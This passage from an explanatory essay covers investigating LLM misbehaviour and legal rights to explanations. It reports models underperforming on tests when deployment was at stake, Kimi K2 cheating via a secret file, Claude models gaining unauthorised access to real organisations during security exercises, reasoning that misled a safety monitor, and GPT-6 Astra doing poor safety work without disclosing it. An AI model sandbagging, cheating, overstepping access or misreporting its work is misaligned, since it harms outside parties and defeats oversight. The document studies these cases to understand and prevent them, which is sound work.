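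That inference is plausible, but a board is also entitled to read its own company's legal reviews, while a landlord isn't, so Kimi might have been following ordinary rules about who may see an internal document. An email to a board member with no money in the company would help to separate these explanations. The researchers raise this difficulty when they ask how one can know what an edit changes, since an edit may alter something besides its target or leave part of the target in place.

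Software can now run investigations of this kind automatically. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a system that produces a written explanation of a model's behaviour along with the results of specific edits to the prompt. The explanations are often compelling, but a language model generates them, so the researchers expect many to be incomplete or partly wrong. They base their evaluation only on the measured results of the edits.

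### When confusion is convenient

Investigators may accept too easily that a model was confused, because that finding is reassuring. This came up in a dispute about the maths test. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had made two changes to the version of the test in an earlier post. In one, the passage about high scores appeared only in a log of changes to the documentation, with a note that the developers were removing it because models shouldn't see it during testing, but that the policy still applied. A model could still learn what a high score would lead to, but it had no reason to read the passage as an instruction. The other cut a confusing sentence from the prompt, lengthened the documentation and marked the passage as meant for developers only.

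Both changes stopped DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 from underperforming, and the post concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the behaviour of both models.

A researcher on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed. That study had varied the consequence of a high score. o3 underperformed when it stood to lose deployment or knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. If a passage about consequences had merely confused o3, the unrelated ones should have confused it too.

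Singh, Kroiz and colleagues replied that the prompt began by saying the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat to deployment would contradict the prompt and confuse the model. The critic then shared results from prompts without that sentence. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, but it never did so significantly for the unrelated consequences. The researchers accepted that this answered their point. They withdrew their strong wording about o3, which they said they had not fully investigated, but kept their conclusion about R1, whose full reasoning they could read.

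The critic also worried more broadly that models often reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted whatever they were inclined to do, and that some edit will nearly always remove bad behaviour and can make the model seem to have been confused all along. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues answered that they hadn't searched for such an edit. They had designed both changes for R1, aiming only to remove confusion, and applied them to o3 without adjustment. Neither change included an instruction not to underperform.

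This is a good answer to the charge of searching, but it doesn't settle why o3 underperformed. A model that misread the documentation would stop underperforming once the edit removed the ambiguity. So might a model that wanted to be deployed but underperformed only when it could interpret this as what the user wanted. Varying the consequences does more to separate these two explanations, because it changes what the model stands to lose.

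Investigators can also ask a model about its own act as if someone else had done it. In a different setting from the same work, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by reading a file that contained a secret number. When the researchers questioned it within its own run, it called this legitimate 80% of the time. When they showed it the run and questioned it as an outside observer, it never called the act legitimate. So Kimi could recognise the act as cheating, and a simple misunderstanding of the rules can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that it did so at the time.

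### Anthropic's two accounts of the same incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures because the models regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning.

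At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that an in-depth analysis was under way. The results came in September and included a fourth incident that the first search had missed. They led Anthropic to change its explanation and attribute the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The company added that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed when the only evidence was what Claude had said.

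Most of the new evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Researchers showed each piece of information that the model had received from its surroundings to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these items as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new information as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. After 72% of them, the reasoning described the information as part of the simulation, and after the rest it didn't address whether the information was real or simulated.

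The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each item looked real, while the original model was working on a task. But it shows that the model could read the evidence correctly.

A second experiment tested the July explanation more directly. If Mythos 5 acted because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have restrained it. Researchers returned to the point just before the model committed to its harmful plan, added signs that the internet was real, and ran it again from there. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the limits of the exercise stayed at about 45%.

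The belief had some effect. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already following that course of action.

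The model's answers were inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% of replies when researchers described the question as private. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed.

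Researchers also applied natural language autoencoders, the tool that produced the uncertain words about deception in the arithmetic case. For 19% of the actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's text indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's text can be made up. Some of its other output described the model as building a justification, but this may only have described the text the model was writing.

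Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly, so the incident doesn't fit neatly into either of the forum post's categories. "Mistake" seems too generous, because the model had ample evidence that it might be causing harm. But nobody has shown that the model knew it was going against its instructions, which the post's sense of "misalignment" would require. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, to include this kind of reasoning.

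### Different models, different remedies

The other incidents also ended in unauthorised access but had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Extra signs that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with it, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced engagement to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model always conceded that nobody had.

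An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and got the answer wrong. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when researchers ran it again from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when they told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always quit within four steps of finding that its original target was gone.

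A clear statement of permissions would probably have prevented the incident with Opus 4.7, and a working exit might have prevented the one with the research model. Neither measure is reliable with Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder of the rules after a few steps. Keeping the exercises off the internet would have stopped all the incidents, whatever the models' motives, but it wouldn't have changed what they were inclined to do.

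Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no single explanation. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may be inclined to conclude that they are in one. Mythos 5's final training also left out some tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it couldn't finish, which Anthropic now considers a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the released model had a median score of 4, and a version trained with a broader set of such tasks had a median of 2.

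Reasoning that misleads the model can also mislead those who read it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The reasoning's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was happening. An investigator who starts from the written reasoning, as model forensics recommends, could be misled in the same way, so investigators need to test the hypothesis that the model was confused as severely as any other.

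The September analysis has weaknesses of its own. The reruns began from transcripts that already contained many of the model's earlier steps, so some of the harmful behaviour may have been a continuation of those steps. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company was also investigating its own product. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

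### Poor work and ethical doubts

A model can also arouse suspicion by doing too little, as GPT-6 Astra did when it did poor work on some safety research tasks and didn't disclose it. The motive is hard to establish in such cases, as an invented example shows. A developer gives a model coding tasks that differ only in their framing. The model completes 20% of the graded items when the tasks are framed as research on improving AI capabilities, and 10% when they are framed as safety research. Within the safety tasks, it does worse when it expresses ethical doubts.

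The tasks are matched, so the gap is good evidence that the framing affects the work. The association with doubts doesn't establish that the model objects to the research and quietly sabotages it, because that association can have other causes.

Suppose half of the safety tasks involve teaching a model to evade monitors, and half don't. On the evasion tasks, the model expresses doubts in 80% of its attempts and completes 6% of the items, whether or not it has expressed doubts. On the others, it expresses doubts in 20% of attempts and completes 14% of the items, again regardless of doubts. The overall rate is 10%. Sorting the attempts by doubts gives:

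With doubts: (80 × 6% + 20 × 14%) / 100 = 7.6%

Without doubts: (20 × 6% + 80 × 14%) / 100 = 12.4%

The model does worse when it has doubts, but the kind of task causes both the doubts and the worse work. Training might have taught the model to make a weak effort on anything that resembles a dangerous request, and to write about ethics in the same situations. The doubts could also come after the model starts failing, if a model that is already failing at a task tends to write down reasons for not doing it.

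The developer could also test earlier versions of the model. If the gap grew during reinforcement learning, that would help locate the problem in training. It wouldn't identify a motive, since reinforcement learning can strengthen either a habit or an objection.

A model that blames its poor work on an obstacle that doesn't exist misleads readers, but this alone doesn't show that it meant to hide the poor work. The false excuse could come from a plan to deceive, or from a tendency, which models also show in harmless cases, to produce plausible but untrue explanations.

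Giving the model an explicit option to decline would help show whether its poor work comes from objections or from habit. A model that objects should decline the tasks it objects to and do about as well on the rest as it does under the capabilities framing. If the cause is habit, the work should stay poor even on tasks the model accepts. The developer could address objections by training the model to state them, but to address a habit it would have to find the part of training that produced it.

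## What explanations can justify in high-stakes decisions

People want explanations of high-stakes decisions for different purposes, and evidence that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A patient may want to challenge a decision, while a hospital may need to decide whether to keep using the system that helped make it.

| Purpose | Question | Evidence that can answer it | What it cannot show |
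|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | What would have changed my result? | Repeated counterfactual tests on the person's own case | That the decision was fair |
| Checking for a forbidden factor | Does the factor change decisions, and in whose favour? | Pairs of cases that differ only in that factor, compared with identical pairs | That related factors have no effect |
| Approving a system | How often does it fail, and for whom? | Trials on realistic cases, with the staff who will use it | That it will do as well on different cases or after an update |
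| Assigning responsibility | What caused the harm, and who could have prevented it? | Records of inputs, model versions and earlier tests, plus reruns | What, if anything, the model wanted |

Self-explanations and traces of a network's computation can suggest what to test for any of these purposes.

### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

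A company can't necessarily avoid these rules by having an employee sign the decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit.

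The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because a customer couldn't easily understand them. But a company can't use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but left that decision to the Austrian court. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

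A company that uses a language model can run counterfactual tests to find out how different data would have changed a result. Suppose a phone company's model reads an application and recommends refusing it. The company runs the original application 20 times, then runs two edited versions 20 times each.

| Version | Recommended for approval |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 20 |
| Missed payment removed | 18 of 20 |
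| Two more years at current address | 3 of 20 |

The company could tell the applicant that the missed payment was decisive and that two more years at the same address would probably not have helped. If the model had recommended approval for the original application in 9 of 20 runs, then to be accurate the company would also have to say that the application might well have succeeded on another run.

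The model's own account of its reasons would not meet the court's standard without such tests. Dun & Bradstreet had already given the customer a simple and plausible account, and the court still required it to explain why its actual result was different. A model's account could also be simple and plausible without explaining the actual result. The company could use the model's account as a first draft, test each reason in it, and send the customer only the reasons that pass.

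### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The current text of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that people make based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness and for emergency medical triage. Someone can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

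The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect, because the equivalent right in the GDPR comes first. Article 86 matters most where someone considers the AI's output but makes the decision themselves, for example when a triage nurse reads a model's recommendation and then examines the patient before deciding.

In that case, a self-explanation could never be enough. The model has no information about whether the nurse read its recommendation before or after forming an opinion, or whether the nurse would have decided the same way without it. The hospital has to record this when the nurse makes the decision. The model's reasons for its recommendation would explain only part of the decision, and they would need the same tests as in the phone company's case.

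Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, kept August 2026 as the general starting date and postponed some parts of the Act. Article 86 is not on the list of postponed provisions, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027.

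Another provision could restrict the right for longer. Under the amended text published on EUR-Lex, if a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the provision would let a bank keep using an unchanged system after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe one under the GDPR. Replacing the language model inside the system might count as a significant change, which would bring the system under the Act.

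BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for official guidelines on what Article 86 requires. BEUC wants explanations to state which data the system used and how it reached the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked. The text of Article 86 doesn't spell out any of these recommendations.

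### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific reasons. Lenders can choose from a checklist on a government sample form, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that this is sufficient only if the chosen reasons are specific and were the principal ones. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who uses a consumer report to turn a person down, including employers and landlords, must notify that person.

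The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models.

The official commentary on that regulation requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. If a language model turns down a car loan because the car is 14 years old but says the applicant's income is too low, the explanation breaks the rule, even though it sounds better. Freedman and Toni often found mismatches of this kind, so a lender that copied a model's explanations into its letters would risk giving many applicants the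 wrong reasons.

Testing every refusal would take many runs, but a lender might be able to test only those with doubtful explanations. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's activations contain information about whether its explanation is sufficient, so a classifier trained on this information could select which explanations to test further. The classifier couldn't supply the reason missing from an explanation, and a lender that uses a commercial chatbot normally has no access to the activations.

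### Checking a triage system for age bias

Suppose a hospital's model reads notes from the emergency department and recommends urgent or routine care. To find out whether it treats older patients differently, the hospital submits each of 1,000 sets of notes twice, once with the patient's age given as 45 and once as 80. The recommendation differs in 60 pairs, or 6%. Allowing for chance, the long-run rate is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%.

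The 60 changes in the age test don't establish that age makes any difference. When the hospital submits another 1,000 pairs in which both versions are identical, the recommendation still differs in 50 of them, so about 50 of the 60 changes would be expected even if age had no effect. The two rates, 6% and 5%, differ by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

The direction of the changes can reveal more than their number. If age had no effect, the younger version would get the more urgent recommendation in about half of the 60 pairs. If the younger version got it in 45 pairs and the older version in 15, random variation alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 tests. The model would be recommending urgent care 3 percentage points less often for the older patients, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the total of 60.

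An even split wouldn't rule out an effect of age either. Age might make urgent care more likely for chest pain and less likely for back pain, so the effects cancel out. The hospital can check by running both versions of each of the 60 pairs another 20 times. If the model recommends urgent care for a patient in 19 of 20 runs at age 45 and in 4 of 20 at age 80, age clearly affects that case.

The hospital could also ask the model whether it used age. Say the hospital starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that it does. Suppose too that a model that uses age would deny it 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would deny it 95% of the time. After a denial, the probability that the model uses age is:

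0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 49%

The denial barely changes the estimate, because both kinds of model would nearly always give it, so it is no reason to stop investigating. An admission would be a reason to investigate further. It would raise the probability that the model uses age to 67%, since a model that uses age is twice as likely to say so as one that doesn't (10% against 5%). Asking about 1,000 cases would provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent answers, because one trained habit of denying bias could produce all the denials.

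A probe also wouldn't show whether the model used the patient's age, because it would almost certainly detect the age in the activations even if the model didn't use it.

Changing "45" to "80" in the paired test leaves other signs of age in place, such as a mention of grandchildren or a long list of medicines, and the model may respond to those. Some edits also produce implausible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. Even when the test accurately measures how much age affects the recommendations, doctors and lawyers have to decide which effects are acceptable, because age can be a legitimate factor in medicine, as it is in the clinic's written rule for chest pain.

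### How explanations affect the people who rely on them

Most proposals for AI in medicine leave the final decision to a doctor, who is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Experiments with clinicians provide only weak evidence that explanations help them do this, although a bad reason can reveal a bad recommendation.

In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each case. Some cases came with predictions from an AI model. Some of these predictions came from a deliberately biased version, which tended, for example, to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

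| | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. Biased predictions lowered it by much more than standard predictions raised it. Explanations may have recovered about 2 points of that loss, but not reliably, since the margin of error ran from a further loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of about 7. Most of the loss remained even though the highlighted areas could have shown an attentive reader that something was wrong with the biased predictions.

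In a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients and chose antidepressants for them. Some descriptions came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system, and the kind of explanation varied. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of experts. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly worse than without any help.

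Both studies used written cases, and their systems were much simpler than today's chatbots. A doctor might expose a weak reason by questioning a chatbot, but the chatbot can also answer each objection with another persuasive paragraph, so the results would not necessarily be better.

Whether an explanation helps depends on how it affects people's response to both good and bad advice. Suppose a model gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. Adding explanations raises the share of correct advice that doctors accept from 85% to 92%, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 30% to 45%. Doctors then accept 63 more correct recommendations and 15 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the added harm (15 × 5 = 75) is greater than the benefit (63). A hospital therefore needs to include wrong advice in its trials and compare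 doctors who see explanations with doctors who don't.

### Opaque systems and tested performance

If explanations don't reliably help people catch errors, a hospital could either refuse to use any system it can't understand or approve systems based on their results alone, and both positions have serious defenders.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely accurate, because if it matched the model in every case, the model would be unnecessary. She also argued that a readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one when the data fits in a table, such as previous convictions or test results.

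A 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues supports the worry about opacity. A readable model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have withdrawn that care. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model. A test on past patients would have missed it, because the pattern made the model's predictions for those patients more accurate.

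On the other side, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate systems. Medicine has often accepted treatments because trials showed that they helped, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London adds that plausible theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. On his view, regulators should require careful tests of how accurate a system is for a specific use.

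The number of extra mistakes a ban on opaque models could cause is easy to calculate. If a readable rule makes mistakes with 8% of patients and an opaque model with 5%, using the rule for 10,000 patients means 300 more mistakes. But the 5% has to be measured on patients like those the hospital will treat, because an overall result can conceal a large risk to a small group. Suppose the model made no serious mistakes in a trial with 1,000 patients, of whom 40 were over 85. That result is compatible with a true rate of serious mistakes of up to about 0.3% for patients in general and up to about 7% for those over 85.

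In the asthma example, a trial that followed patients after the model had influenced their care could also have revealed the problem, at some risk to the patients, so the example doesn't show that only readable models are safe. The aspirin comparison also has a weakness, because a drug's chemistry stays the same, while a developer can replace a language model at any time, which makes the earlier trial less relevant.

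The strength of each side's case depends on the available alternatives. Where a readable rule does about as well, decision-makers have little reason to accept an opaque model, especially if people have a right to contest the decision. But a simple rule can't be applied directly to the free text of a doctor's letter. One compromise is to have a language model extract the facts from the letter, then apply a written rule to those facts. With the clinic's chest-pain rule, the model would record whether the tracing was abnormal and whether the troponin was elevated, and the rule would determine the score. A patient could then check the recorded facts against the letter, and anyone could reproduce the decision from them. However, the system would ignore anything in the letter that the rule doesn't cover.

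Methods that look inside a network can also help after approval. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) reports that two quantitative analysts at Barclays have developed a way to monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation. In an earlier paper, the two analysts explored using such methods to analyse financial text and detect bias and made-up answers, among other tasks.

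A bank can use a monitor of this kind to decide which outputs to check first. Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 replies contain a made-up figure, and a monitor flags 80% of those replies and 5% of the others. It will flag 80 bad replies and 495 good ones, so only 14% of the flagged replies are actually bad. The monitor is still useful, because staff can find most of the bad replies by checking 575 instead of 10,000. But a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a reply, and it would not explain to a customer why the bank had refused them a loan.

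### Responsibility for harm

Courts can often decide who must pay for harm without deciding what a model believed or intended. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how ordinary law can deal with a chatbot's false statement.

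Counterfactual tests can help establish what caused the harm. In the phone shop example, the model misled 70 of 100 customers with the sales instruction and 2 of 100 without it. If the instruction never prevented a misleading answer, about 68 of the 70 misled customers wouldn't have been misled without it. The chance that the instruction made the difference for any one of the 70 is therefore about 97%, well over the 50% that civil courts usually require. In the triage example, age accounts for only about 10 of the 60 changes, so a patient whose only evidence was the total couldn't show that age had probably changed the decision.

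A claim against the company that developed the model is harder. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* examines how American courts could treat such claims under tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm. The main route is negligence, where the claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. But developers generally have no duty in negligence to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding someone. The victim may have no claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless.

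Ramakrishnan illustrates the gap with a stock trader who keeps parrots. If a parrot escapes and repeats something about the markets, a stranger who loses money by following its advice can't sue the trader. Current doctrine would treat the developer of the fraudulent model much the same way, although most people would see the two cases as very different.

One solution would be to treat the model like an employee and make the developer liable for its wrongs. Ramakrishnan sees no great difficulty in attributing intentions to a system that pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious. Careless mistakes are harder to handle, because a court would need a standard of reasonable care for the model. It could compare the model's diagnoses with those of competent doctors. But if nearly all doctors use the same model, its error rate becomes the standard, so the model can never fall below it.

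Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that courts recognise a duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release systems that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. The victim of the fraud would have to prove what the model did and that the developer had been careless, but not that the model had a mind.

A 2023 case offers some precedent for this. New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had committed fraud, even though the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known about the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Similarly, if a developer's tests showed that a model lied to customers when told to maximise profit, the developer could hardly argue that later lies were unforeseeable.

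Some laws already describe AI behaviour by comparison with human crimes. California's law on the most advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the model intended anything in the human sense, but investigators may still need to establish what information the model had. In the phone shop example, it matters that the prompt included the data sheet with the real battery life. Investigators can use model forensics to establish such facts and to find out whether the developer could have prevented the behaviour.

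Ramakrishnan's other proposal would make it easier to prove negligence. Victims usually can't see how a developer trained or tested its model, so they struggle to show exactly what the developer did wrong. Under the proposed rule, evidence that the model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough to take the case to a jury. Malfunctions would include encouraging a user to commit suicide and behaviour that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but wouldn't have to. Many states already have a similar rule for defective products. Both proposals would extend existing law, and courts may not adopt them.

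Liability could also discourage the research that makes explanations possible, because a developer that investigates why its model deceives people creates evidence that a claimant can later use against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the fact aren't enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks of their models.
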